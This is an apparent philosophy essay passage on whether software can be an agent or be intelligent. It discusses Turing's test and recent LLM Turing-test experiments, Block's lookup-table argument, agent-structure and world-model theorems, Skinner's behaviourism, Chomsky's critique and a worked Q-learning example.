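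Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which tests whether a student understands something or has learnt it by rote. In his example, the witness has written a sonnet that begins by comparing somebody to a summer's day. The witness explains that "a spring day" wouldn't scan and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

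Jefferson had a defence that Turing did not consider. People are built much alike, so someone who knows from their own case that feelings lie behind such answers has reason to expect feelings in other people too. That reason is much weaker for a machine that produces its answers in a very different way. The oral examination is the stronger part of Turing's reply, since teachers do accept good answers as proof of understanding without looking inside a student's head. But they are examining human beings, whom they already assume to be capable of understanding.

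Ada Lovelace's objection is closer to the dispute about agency. In 1842 she wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never finished, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing first answered a variant of this objection, that machines can never surprise us. He replied that machines often surprised him, mainly because he did his calculations in a hurry. He didn't expect this to satisfy a critic, who could say that the machine deserves no credit for such surprises.

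Turing's better answer was that a machine could learn. One could program something like a child's mind rather than an adult's and then teach it, partly by reward and punishment, as he had already tried to do with a simple machine. The teacher would know little about what was going on inside the pupil, so it would be strange to insist that the machine could do only what somebody knew how to order it to do.

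In 1951 Turing said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that its makers had not anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had "originated something". Proudfoot derives a test for free action from this remark in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022). On this test, a machine is the origin of what it does if it seems so to average educators who are teaching it to generalise from experience.

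Full agency surely involves originating what one does, but a teacher's surprise is poor evidence of this. The weather surprises forecasters, yet it originates nothing in the relevant sense. Turing requires that the behaviour be interesting, and Proudfoot requires that it result from teaching. These conditions exclude the weather, but Lovelace could still ask whether the machine had a reason for what it did, and she could not learn that from the teacher's reaction.

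### Definition, evidence or reaction

Commentators have read the test in at least three ways, and what a pass proves depends on which of them is right.

Turing called the game a criterion for thinking, and in 1952 he said that he did not want to give a definition. Many, including Poole and Mackworth in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, have nonetheless taken him to be defining intelligence, so that thinking consists in behaving as if one thinks. Turing's writings offer little support for this reading, and he conceded that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose the game. Copeland concludes that success is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary, much as breathing spontaneously is sufficient but not necessary for being alive.

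A second possibility, which the philosopher James Moor defended in 1976, is that success is evidence that the machine imitates, or even duplicates, whatever in a human brain is responsible for thought. Evidence can mislead, so someone who opened up a successful player and found an enormous table of ready-made replies could reconsider. Poole and Mackworth's remark that intelligence cannot be faked makes most sense on this view, as a conjecture, which experiments can support or undermine, that conversation is too varied for any simple substitute for intelligence to work.

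Proudfoot prefers a third reading, on which the test measures how people respond to a machine. In 1948 Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing's properties. Proudfoot compares intelligence to colour or beauty, which many philosophers explain partly through the reactions of normal observers in normal conditions. On this reading, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in the actual world, with no restriction on the questions.

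This explains some odd features of the game. If Turing only wanted to measure a machine's abilities, he could have set it a series of problems, without hiding it, pairing it with a rival or requiring it to deceive anybody. He also asked how often the interrogator would be wrong, not how well the machine would answer. A drawback is that, on this view, a machine could stop being intelligent without changing, if average interrogators became harder to impress.

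### The experiments

In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego released the results of a three-party test with language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a conversation. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), also includes a longer replication.

They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness. The judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages per game.

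The experimenters told every language model to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news and the rules of the game. They also told some models to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows the percentage of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

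| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges cannot pick out the human more often than chance, which is half the time. Judges in both groups judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human significantly more often than they chose the real person, and it won 73 per cent of its games overall. Without the persona, it won 36 per cent.

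Even 36 per cent would have met Turing's forecast, because judges were right only 64 per cent of the time. It is harder to tell whether the machine would have passed his test, since he compared the machine with a man pretending to be a woman and this experiment had no such game. If men fool interrogators in 30 games out of 100, for example, a machine that fools them in 36 has passed. Requiring the machine to succeed half the time is stricter than Turing's test unless men succeed at least that often.

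Because five minutes is short, 205 new participants from Prolific talked for fifteen minutes in the replication and exchanged nearly three times as many messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Judges became rather better at spotting ELIZA, but they still could not reliably tell either language model from a person.

Another replication moved the game to Finland, where the experimenters expected the language and culture to make imitation more difficult, but they were wrong, at least by their preregistered criterion. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games, in which 17 judges identified the model, 16 took it for the human and three could not decide. Because there were so few games, the true rate of correct answers among judges who decided could plausibly lie anywhere between about 35 and 69 per cent, so Finns may still be somewhat better than chance.

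Machines have done much worse when people can hear them. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged human speakers to be human 87 per cent of the time in English, and the best machine 38 per cent. In Chinese the figures were 70 and 37 per cent. The machines included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer ones may well do better, but the gap shows how much typing helps the machine. Turing deliberately excluded the voice from his game, so this result would probably not have troubled him.

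### What a pass is evidence of

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, although the model presumably had the same knowledge and reasoning ability without it. This is a problem for anyone who treats the game as a measure of intelligence. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model without a prompt. Both points are fair as a defence of the machine's pass, but neither is a reason to count slang towards intelligence.

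The judges mostly did not look for intelligence. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12 per cent. The most common reasons for their verdicts concerned style, such as a typing error. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Judges were especially likely to be right when they picked the witness who did not know something that any AI should know. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game tests humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a witness fits a judge's idea of a human. This would explain how a program could seem more human than people do. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if somebody had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

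They also argue that a machine cannot pass by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. This is less convincing than it sounds, because a machine that is good at slang and typing errors can beat most people if those are what judges go by. Comparing the machine with a real person does not change the judges' criteria.

These results also create difficulties for Proudfoot's reading. LLaMa with its persona won 45 per cent of games against undergraduates and 65 per cent on Prolific, so someone has to decide which group consists of average interrogators. More seriously, her formula concerns whether a machine appears intelligent, whereas judges in the game decide which witness appears human. A witness can therefore win by seeming less intelligent when judges take ignorance as a sign of being human.

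The results are easier to accept if a pass is only evidence. A judge is about three times as likely to choose GPT-4.5 with its persona as ELIZA (73 per cent against 23), so one win shows little. After wins with three separate judges, the odds that the player is GPT-4.5 rather than ELIZA have risen about 32-fold. A long run of wins therefore makes it very unlikely that the player is following a few simple rules. It is good evidence that the machine can keep track of a conversation and suit its replies to the other person, which is a considerable part of what people mean by intelligence.

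Success in the imitation game is much weaker evidence of reasoning or expertise, which can now be tested more directly, without asking whether a machine can pass for a person. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a comment in *Nature* arguing that no single test is definitive but that evidence accumulates. The comment notes that some current systems perform comparably to human experts, which goes well beyond what the game requires.

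### Does the player act?

The player acts, in the broad sense, when it sends a message that changes what the judge believes. It also has something like a goal. It was instructed to convince the judge that it was human, and using slang or getting a sum wrong serves that goal well.

The human witnesses, like the machine, got their goal from the experimenters, so the source of the goal does not distinguish them. A defender of the full sense of "agent" will say that a student took on the goal for reasons of her own, such as course credit or fun, and could have abandoned it halfway through. This may be the right distinction, but a judge cannot draw it from five minutes of typing in which both witnesses are trying to win.

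The game also tests little of what Poole's criteria require. The player's goal never changes, its environment is one judge, and its actions affect only the verdict. Turing ruled out "practical demonstrations", so a player can boast of its strength without having to show it.

Wong nevertheless treats the test as a behavioural test for agency. Thinking a problem through is something one does, so a machine that can think can also act, at least mentally. On this view, a program could have mental agency before it could control a body, the reverse of the order in humans and other animals. But the argument depends on inferring that a machine can think from the fact that it passes the test, and the persona and the small talk put that inference in doubt.

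He also considers the test stricter than a test for agency needs to be. Animals that cannot converse still move around and do things, so one could also test whether a machine's movements are indistinguishable from an animal's. Any such test would be unfair to agents that behave unlike the ones we know.

When he considered ChatGPT in early 2025, he was unimpressed that experts could still recognise its answers. He thought they were recognising its style, just as a philosopher can tell from somebody's writing whether they trained at Harvard, Heidelberg or Hunan. He thought researchers had better reasons for doubt, because ChatGPT did poorly on puzzles that test abstraction and they did not understand how its architecture produced its abilities. Models have since become much better at reasoning, so the main doubt is now about architecture, and a longer conversation would not remove it.

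In 2012 the computer scientist Barbara Grosz proposed a more demanding test, which Poole and Mackworth quote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*. She argued that language is closely tied to human cooperation, so a test should use it for some purpose other than tricking people. She asked whether we can imagine a computer working on a team, over the long term and in uncertain, changing environments, without its teammates noticing that it is not human. Poole and Mackworth add that an equal team member has to know when to ask a question and when to do nothing, and that researchers could start with simple group tasks and move on to harder ones.

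This is a much better test of acting. Over several months a team's goals will change and its plans will fail, and a colleague who agrees on Monday to do something by Friday has to do it. A machine that only sounded cooperative would soon hinder the team. But Grosz still required the machine to pass for human, which seems to be a mistake. A machine that answers at four in the morning and reads a long report in seconds will not pass for human, however well it works with others. Turing had already conceded that his own game might be unfair to machines in this way. It would be more useful to ask whether the team comes to rely on the machine as it would on a good human colleague. Even if it did, a critic like Searle could accept that the machine was an excellent colleague but deny that it had any reasons of its own for helping.

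Roboticists at Brown University object to the test's reliance on language. In *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), they describe language models as extremely sophisticated "calculators" for words. They accept that such models have, by many measures, passed Turing's test, but conclude that he was wrong to regard language without a body as a sufficient test of intelligence. In *Elephants Still Don't Play Chess* (2026), Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins explain part of what they think is missing. Chess programs were simply given the position on the board, whereas a robot has to act to find out what its situation is.

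Copeland describes one of these older robots, Herbert, which was built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It searched cluttered offices for empty soda cans and carried them to the rubbish, while people kept moving things around. A player of the imitation game can also gather information, by asking the judge a question, but it never has to find anything in a room. Turing himself recommended trying abstract tasks like chess, but also giving a machine the best sense organs that money can buy and teaching it to speak as one teaches a child.

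Tellex and Watkins are right that a program could win the game and be helpless in an office. But that doesn't show that the program lacks intelligence, just as losing the ability to move doesn't show that a person lacks it. They might answer that such a person learnt what words mean by moving around and handling things, and that a language model never did. That claim about how understanding develops needs more support than the fact that robots still work poorly in offices.

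## The machine that looks up every answer

A machine might win the imitation game only because its judges were gullible. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that would not depend on gullible judges, because it has a sensible answer to anything anyone could type. He argued that it would still have no intelligence, by which he meant thought or reason. If he is right, an agent can act intelligently without being intelligent, and premise 5 of the argument for software agency is false.

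### A better behavioural definition

Block began by strengthening the definition of intelligence he wanted to refute. Turing's test makes intelligence depend on judges, who may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or be fooled by a program like ELIZA. Block therefore dropped the judge and granted, for the sake of argument, that a behaviourist can say which replies are "sensible" without relying on the idea of intelligence. A machine might succeed once by luck, so he also required it to be disposed to reply sensibly to whatever else the interrogator might have typed.

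Block's final version defines conversational intelligence as the capacity, rather than the disposition, to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. Someone who is paralysed, or who sees an advantage in pretending to be stupid, may be intelligent without being disposed to say anything sensible. They still have the capacity, in that they would reply sensibly if their muscles worked or their motives changed.

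This version survives the usual objections to behaviourism. A good actor can pretend to be in pain, so pain behaviour doesn't prove pain. But it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. Poole and Mackworth make much the same point when they say that intelligence cannot be faked, but Block offered his machine as an exception.

### How the machine works

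A typist can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so only finitely many typed conversations fit into an hour. Block imagined a large, clever and well-funded team listing every such conversation in which the second party's lines are all sensible. To keep the character consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say over a teletype.

1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
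2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

A more economical version stores a tree, with a single reply to each thing the interrogator might type at each point.

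The machine has the capacity that Block defined, but he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that point in that conversation. Block compared it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and looks like a genius until we find out that he is passing each one's moves on to the other.

One might object that every program owes its cleverness to its programmers. Block replied that if people gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it. His argument doesn't depend on the programmers anyway, since he held that a table that came into existence by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, even though nobody had written its replies. He denied that the machine is intelligent because it only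 matches a string and reads out the next line.

Block did not require a machine to work as people do, and he would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. He ruled out only one way of producing sensible replies, which is to look up every one. He admitted that he couldn't say what "richness" of processing intelligence requires, but this is not a serious gap. If a definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, we could reject it without having a better one.

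He also extended the argument from talk to action. A robot whose eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots can receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time. In principle, programmers could list them all and store a suitable movement for each.

### The size of the table

Suppose a conversation runs to 500 words and, at each word, about three choices would keep it sensible. The number of conversations is then

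3⁵⁰⁰ = 10^(500 × 0.477) ≈ 4 × 10²³⁸.

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if every atom could store a whole conversation, the table would need more than 10¹⁵⁸ universes. Block considered a larger table. He assumed that an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

The tree is smaller because it branches only at the interrogator's words. If the interrogator types half of the 500 words, the tree has about 3²⁵⁰, or 2 × 10¹¹⁹, branches, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Three choices per word is also too low an estimate for the interrogator's words, because they don't have to make sense.

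Real computers run out of storage much sooner. A table with just one bit for each 27-word conversation would need 3²⁷, or about 7.6 × 10¹², bits, which would nearly fill a one-terabyte disc (8 × 10¹² bits). A thousand such discs would allow about six more words. So the language models in Jones and Bergen's experiment weren't looking up whole conversations.

### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

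Block thought a merely possible counterexample was enough to refute the behavioural definition, because the definition is a claim about what intelligence is. He added that if matter were infinitely divisible, the machine's tapes might fit into a human head, and that any law the machine broke would be a law of physics, not of psychology.

His first point is a good reply to anyone who offers a definition, but it has less force against the conjecture that no machine we could actually build would converse this well without intelligence.

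Dennett suggested a different defence to Block, which was to redefine intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion, where the resources needed multiply with every further step of the task. Block answered that this gives up behaviourism, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the agent. He also argued that the condition may be either too weak or too strong. If the machine only has to delay the explosion long enough to pass a reasonable test, some ingenious variant of his table might meet the condition. If it has to avoid the explosion entirely, human beings may not meet the condition, since our minds may only delay it too.

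The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepted that the table is conceivable but argued that a conversation can rule it out. The first of his argument's two steps uses random sampling. Suppose a machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations. If somebody draws 1,000 of them at random, the probability that the machine replies sensibly in more than three-quarters is below e^(−62.5), or about 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that does this well therefore almost certainly has a general capacity.

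The second step limits the storage. Shieber took from physics an estimate that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits, and rounded it up to 10²⁰⁰, or about 2⁶⁷⁰, to be safe. English carries about five bits of information per word, which amounts to 32 choices instead of three, so the universe could not hold a table for conversations longer than roughly 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. With three choices per word, the limit is about 420 words, so a 500-word conversation is too long for a table to cover on either estimate. *Calculating the critical Turing Test length* (Shieber, 2014), a supplement to a later paper, relates the longest test a table could pass to the radius of its storage and the density of the information in it.

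This is a strong argument against the pure table, but it holds only if conversations are drawn at random from all possible ones, and real judges are more predictable. Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk. With such judges, a modest stock of replies to common remarks, combined with ELIZA's tricks, would do much better than the share of possible conversations it covers suggests. Block had proposed such a hybrid.

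Ruling out a lookup table doesn't establish intelligence either. Shieber assumes that anything that replies sensibly without enormous storage is intelligent. But Block described a computer that tracks every particle in a philosopher's body and types whatever the philosopher would have typed. It uses no giant table, and he thought it arguably wouldn't be doing philosophy. This case is much less clear than the toaster, though, and many people would say that such a complete simulation does think.

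### The table and Poole's criteria

Poole's criteria require more than sensible talk, so they might exclude the lookup table even though Block's definition does not. The first criterion is that an agent's actions suit its goals and circumstances. If Aunt Bertha wants to be home for supper, the programmers will have made her replies shorter towards the end of the hour, and an observer will see a person acting on a goal.

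The table is also flexible, with branches for an interrogator who changes the subject or asks it to argue the opposite case. It cannot discuss news from after the programmers finished their work, but Block pointed out that an intelligent castaway could not discuss recent news either.

The machine even seems to learn. Suppose the interrogator explains in the tenth minute that a "blick" is a spoon with a hole in it, and asks in the fortieth whether a blick is any good for soup. The machine correctly says no, because it looks up its reply under everything typed so far, including the explanation. The explanation only led it to a different branch of an unchanged table, but if learning means that earlier experience improves later behaviour, the machine has learnt a word. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* describes agents of this type, which look up each action under the whole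 list of their past percepts, and notes that they would need infinite memory in most environments.

The remaining criterion is that an agent chooses sensibly given what it can perceive and compute. On one reading, an agent should do well with whatever resources it has. The table passes, because it does well with a huge memory and hardly any ability to compute. On another reading, an intelligent agent must have limited memory and time. The table then fails, but this verdict depends on the size of its memory, which can't be determined from its replies alone.

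Poole and Mackworth can hardly give the second reply while judging agents "solely" by how they act. Their most consistent answer is probably that the table would be intelligent if it existed, but that it can't exist. This answer does little harm in engineering, where nobody will encounter such a table. But as an account of what intelligence is, it implies that something would be intelligent even if all it did was find its place in a list.

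### From behaviour to structure

Behaviour might still be good evidence of what is inside a machine, even if it isn't proof. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture, a question in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are. *Agent structure problem*, a page by Dovetail, a research group in the field, conjectures that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. If the conjecture is false, the group expects that some highly reliable systems would lack that structure and be less dangerous.

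Garrabrant did not think that a giant table directly refutes the conjecture, because filling in such a table might require an agent-like process. He therefore allowed the structure to lie in the program's causal history. Aunt Bertha's table meets this condition because a team of agents wrote it. But this defends the conjecture by locating the agency in the programmers, where Block had located the intelligence.

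*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) considers the machine's internal structure. Its working hypothesis is that an agent has a model of the world, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of its values for choosing among them. Good performance is weak evidence of this structure unless the environments vary widely. For example, a program that always keeps to the left-hand wall will get out of any maze without loops, though it has neither a model nor a plan. To exclude lookup tables as well, the post suggests limiting the program's length.

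*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) shows how to calculate such a limit. A table that stores N questions and N answers, all different, takes up at least 2N log₂(2N) bits, even with the best compression. So about 31,400 correct answers are enough to show that a million-bit program isn't just a table. If we don't know the program's length, no finite number of answers would show this. That supports Wong's demand for evidence about architecture as well as behaviour, although the only architectural fact needed here is the program's length.

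### What a competent agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have a model of its environment that others can recover from its choices.

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The agent has at least two actions to choose from, and can get from any state to any other.
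- The probability P that an action leads from one state to another does not change over time.
- Given a goal and the history so far, the agent always chooses the same action.
- Goals can be sequences of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

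|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.15 of the truth for goals of 21 steps, and within about 0.02 for goals of 1,001 steps.

The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.3. Its goal is either to step left and then have the door open at most r times in ten pushes, or to step right and then have it open more than r times. With r = 2, the probability of at most two openings is 0.38, so a perfect robot steps right. With r = 3, the probability of at most three is 0.65, so it steps left. An observer who sees the robot switch from right to left when r changes from 2 to 3 can infer that a push succeeds with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. More pushes narrow the range, and the same method works for every other action and state.

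Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent reveals nothing of this kind if it pursues goals only for the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals.

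The theorem applies to lookup tables, but not to Block's conversations. A remark can't be unsaid, so the interrogator and the machine can't return to an earlier state, and the machine can't see what the interrogator is thinking. In the 20-state world there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. For bets on fifty tries, r can take 51 values, so a table needs 2,000 × 51 = 102,000 first moves, plus 400 entries for finding the way from any state to any other. This table would fit on an ordinary computer and succeed at all the goals that the proof uses. The observer could work out the probabilities from the points where the first moves switch from right to left.

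Such a table contains a model much as a railway timetable contains the speeds of the trains. Anyone can work out the speeds from the timetable, but the timetable doesn't use them to predict anything. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The theorem is a good answer to the suspicion that an agent could succeed at many long tasks through tricks that carry no information about the world. It doesn't answer Block, who could grant that the table holds a great deal of information and still ask what the machine does with it.

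*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the state they are in. In the proof, an agent can do as well as possible by placing the right bet with its first action and then moving at random, and it may reach its goal without knowing that it has. The world model can be recovered, but only the agent's first bet depends on it.

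*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent does well on average, and derives a requirement on its memory. If two histories make clearly different futures likely, and the tasks test for the difference, the agent's memory must distinguish the histories. Block's table meets this requirement trivially because it stores every history separately. A small program doesn't have room for that, so it has to work out which differences matter and forget the rest, which is closer to the richness Block was looking for. However, Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must track differences its goals never test.

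## Skinner's pigeon and the program trained by reward

Block's table seemed to learn a word although nothing in it changed, whereas pigeons and programs trained by reward do change with experience. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who trained pigeons with rewards, held that an animal's purposes explain none of its behaviour. Engineers who train programs in much the same way call those programs agents.

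### The pigeon in the box

A hungry pigeon stands in a box with a small disc, called a key, on one wall and a food tray below it. If the pigeon pecks the key while the key is lit, grain drops into the tray. Pecking a dark key does nothing. Before long the pigeon pecks steadily when the key is lit and rarely at other times.

Skinner called this kind of behaviour "operant", because it operates on the environment, and called the learning "operant conditioning". Grain is a reinforcer, a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. According to *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect* (2018), Skinner suggested in 1969 that psychologists should analyse stimulus, response and reinforcer together as a unit. Here they are the lit key, the peck and the grain.

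An untrained pigeon might never peck the key by chance, so the experimenter shapes its behaviour in stages. At first the bird gets grain for turning towards the key, then only for stepping towards it, then only for bringing its beak close, and finally only for pecking it. Each stage makes a rare movement common, and the next stage builds on that movement.

A pigeon doesn't need grain after every peck to keep pecking. *Schedules of Reinforcement* (2015) traces this discovery to a Saturday afternoon when Skinner was running out of the food pellets he made for his rats. He wondered why every press of the bar had to be rewarded, and began to reward only one press a minute. The rats kept pressing. If the pellets stop altogether, pressing gradually dies out, which psychologists call extinction.

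### Skinner on purposes and machines

Skinner explained a trained pigeon's pecking by the grain that had followed its earlier pecks. Most people who watch the bird will say that it pecks in order to get grain, but he thought that grain still to come could not cause the present peck. We could instead say that the bird wants grain and expects pecking to bring it, but we infer both from the pecking and would then have to explain them by the same history of pecks and grain.

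In *Why I am Not a Cognitive Psychologist*, Skinner discussed pigeons that learn to match a white key to white objects. He argued that the experimenter attaches the key to the objects as a label, by deciding when to deliver food, whereas a cognitive psychologist might say that the bird does. Inner processes, he wrote, "even if real, would be no closer to an explanation" than the arrangement in the box.

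Skinner kept the word "purpose" and used it to describe how behaviour is related to the things that control it, which its outward form may not reveal. In his example, two men walk from Grand Central Terminal to Central Park by the same streets. One knows New York, and each turn brings him to a street that has led to the park before. The other has never been there, and each turn brings him to a street that is right according to his map. Skinner called the first man's behaviour contingency-shaped, because its consequences have formed it, and the second man's rule-governed. He considered this a real difference in purpose. An observer who only watched them walk would miss it unless a misprint in the map sent the second man the wrong way.

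Skinner thought most machines of the time resembled the man with the map, because people had worked out the rules and built them in. But he wrote in 1969 that the contrast between people and machines loses its force once consequences shape the machine's behaviour too. Such a machine's behaviour has a purpose in the sense just given. It also has meaning, because one can infer from it what the machine has been exposed to, and it is original, because the designer may not have foreseen it. Skinner wrote, "The real question is not whether machines think but whether men do", and he thought the only difference that could not be removed at the time was what people and machines are made of.

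This helps a defender of software agency less than it seems to. Skinner put machines and people in the same category by denying that people are agents in the full sense. He held that designers do for a machine what evolution and upbringing do for a person, and that we should not look for ultimate responsibility in either. In *Agents versus Agency*, Watters quotes his 1971 remark that "autonomous man" serves to explain only what we cannot yet explain in other ways. She observes that behaviourism, supposedly long dead, is still everywhere in computing, an industry that now sells its products as "agents".

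### Turing's machine with pleasure and pain

Two decades earlier, Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* had described a machine of the kind Skinner had in mind. Its table of instructions starts out mostly blank. When the machine reaches a situation with no entry in the table, it picks an action at random and enters that choice provisionally. A pleasure signal from the teacher makes all the provisional entries permanent, and a pain signal cancels them.

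Turing trained such a machine on paper until it could carry out any computation, given an external memory. He was a little disappointed, because the process was not much like teaching a child. One weakness is that if the machine makes a good choice and then a bad one, the pain signal erases both. In 1950 he added that reward and punishment can at best be part of teaching, because the number of signals limits how much a pupil can learn from them. He proposed giving the machine orders as well.

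Turing and Skinner both thought that consequences could organise behaviour that nobody had written down in advance, and both counted the unexpected results as original. They also judged people and machines by the same standard. But Turing described learning as a process inside the machine, in which provisional entries become permanent or disappear. Skinner expected that we would learn nothing new about behaviour from a machine that simulated human behaviour, because we would have to know what people do before we could be sure that the simulation was correct. Turing hoped that people would come to speak of machines as thinking, while Skinner hoped they would stop using thought to explain what people do.

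### Chomsky's engineer

The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked Skinner's refusal to theorise about what happens inside an organism. In a review of Skinner's book on language, he wrote that one would naturally expect to need knowledge of the internal structure of a complex organism or machine to predict its behaviour (Chomsky, 1959). In *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*, Chomsky (1971) gave the example of an engineer who has to find out how an unfamiliar device works and can observe only how its outputs depend on its inputs. A rational engineer would form a theory of the device's internal states and test it against further evidence.

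A turnstile that opens at every third coin is a simple case. Anyone who considers only the latest coin will see the gate sometimes open and sometimes stay shut. An engineer who supposes there is a counter inside can predict every opening.

Skinner's best reply is that the turnstile's history predicts when it will open just as well as a counter inside it does. The rule "It opens at the third coin since it last opened" mentions no counter. The engineer inferred the counter from the record of coins and openings, so it cannot be better supported than that record. Skinner did not deny that there is something inside. He expected that scientists would one day observe an organism's momentary state and use it instead of its history to predict what it would do. Until then, he argued, physiologists could learn what to look for from a careful description of behaviour.

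This is a fair defence against the charge that Skinner ignored the facts, but it does not show that theories about internal mechanisms are useless. An engineer who suspects that the machine contains an electrical counter will predict that cutting the power after two coins resets the count to zero. Someone who knows only the rule about the third coin would have no reason to try this.

Chomsky's other example is harder for Skinner, because people constantly produce sentences they have never heard or said, and so have no history of reinforcement for them. Skinner called knowing a language a "repertoire", and Chomsky asked in what sense an English speaker's repertoire includes a new English sentence but no Chinese sentence. Skinner's followers answered that the new sentence is similar to familiar ones. Chomsky replied that, as far as anyone knew, this similarity could be defined only with a grammar,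 and a grammar is a theory of the speaker's internal states.

Skinner had also argued that physics advanced when it stopped attributing wishes to falling bodies, and that psychology should do the same. Chomsky pointed out that physicists stopped because rocks have no wishes, but whether people have them is the question at issue. He was willing to accept the very weak form of behaviourism proposed by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, and said that any reasonable person is a behaviourist in that sense, since it requires only that conjectures eventually be tested against observation.

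### How a program learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its choices to collect more of a numerical reward over time. Its terms correspond closely to Skinner's. The program observes a state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Turing's difficulty remains, because a reward often arrives long after the choice that made it possible, which makes it hard to decide which of several choices deserves the credit.

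Q-learning, a widely used method, deals with this by storing a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The value is an estimate of all the reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the program calculates an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

R is the reward the program has just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action that currently looks best there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms are a new estimate of the action's value, and the third is the old estimate. The program then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one.

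Suppose a program controls a simulated rat in a box with a lever. At the start of each trial the rat can groom itself, which brings a reward of 2 and ends the trial, or press the lever. Pressing brings no reward but makes a pellet appear. The rat can then eat the pellet, for a reward of 10, or leave it, for 0. Let γ be 0.9, let all values start at 0, and let each value move half of the way towards the fresh estimate. If the rat presses and eats on every trial, the values change like this:

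| Trial | Error after pressing | New value of pressing | Error after eating | New value of eating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 8.75 |
| After many trials | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

On the first trial, the program learns only that eating is good. On the second, pressing leads to a state that now has value, so pressing gains value even though it has never brought a reward directly. Pressing is then worth 2.25, more than the 2 that grooming can yield. A program that compared only immediate rewards would keep grooming.

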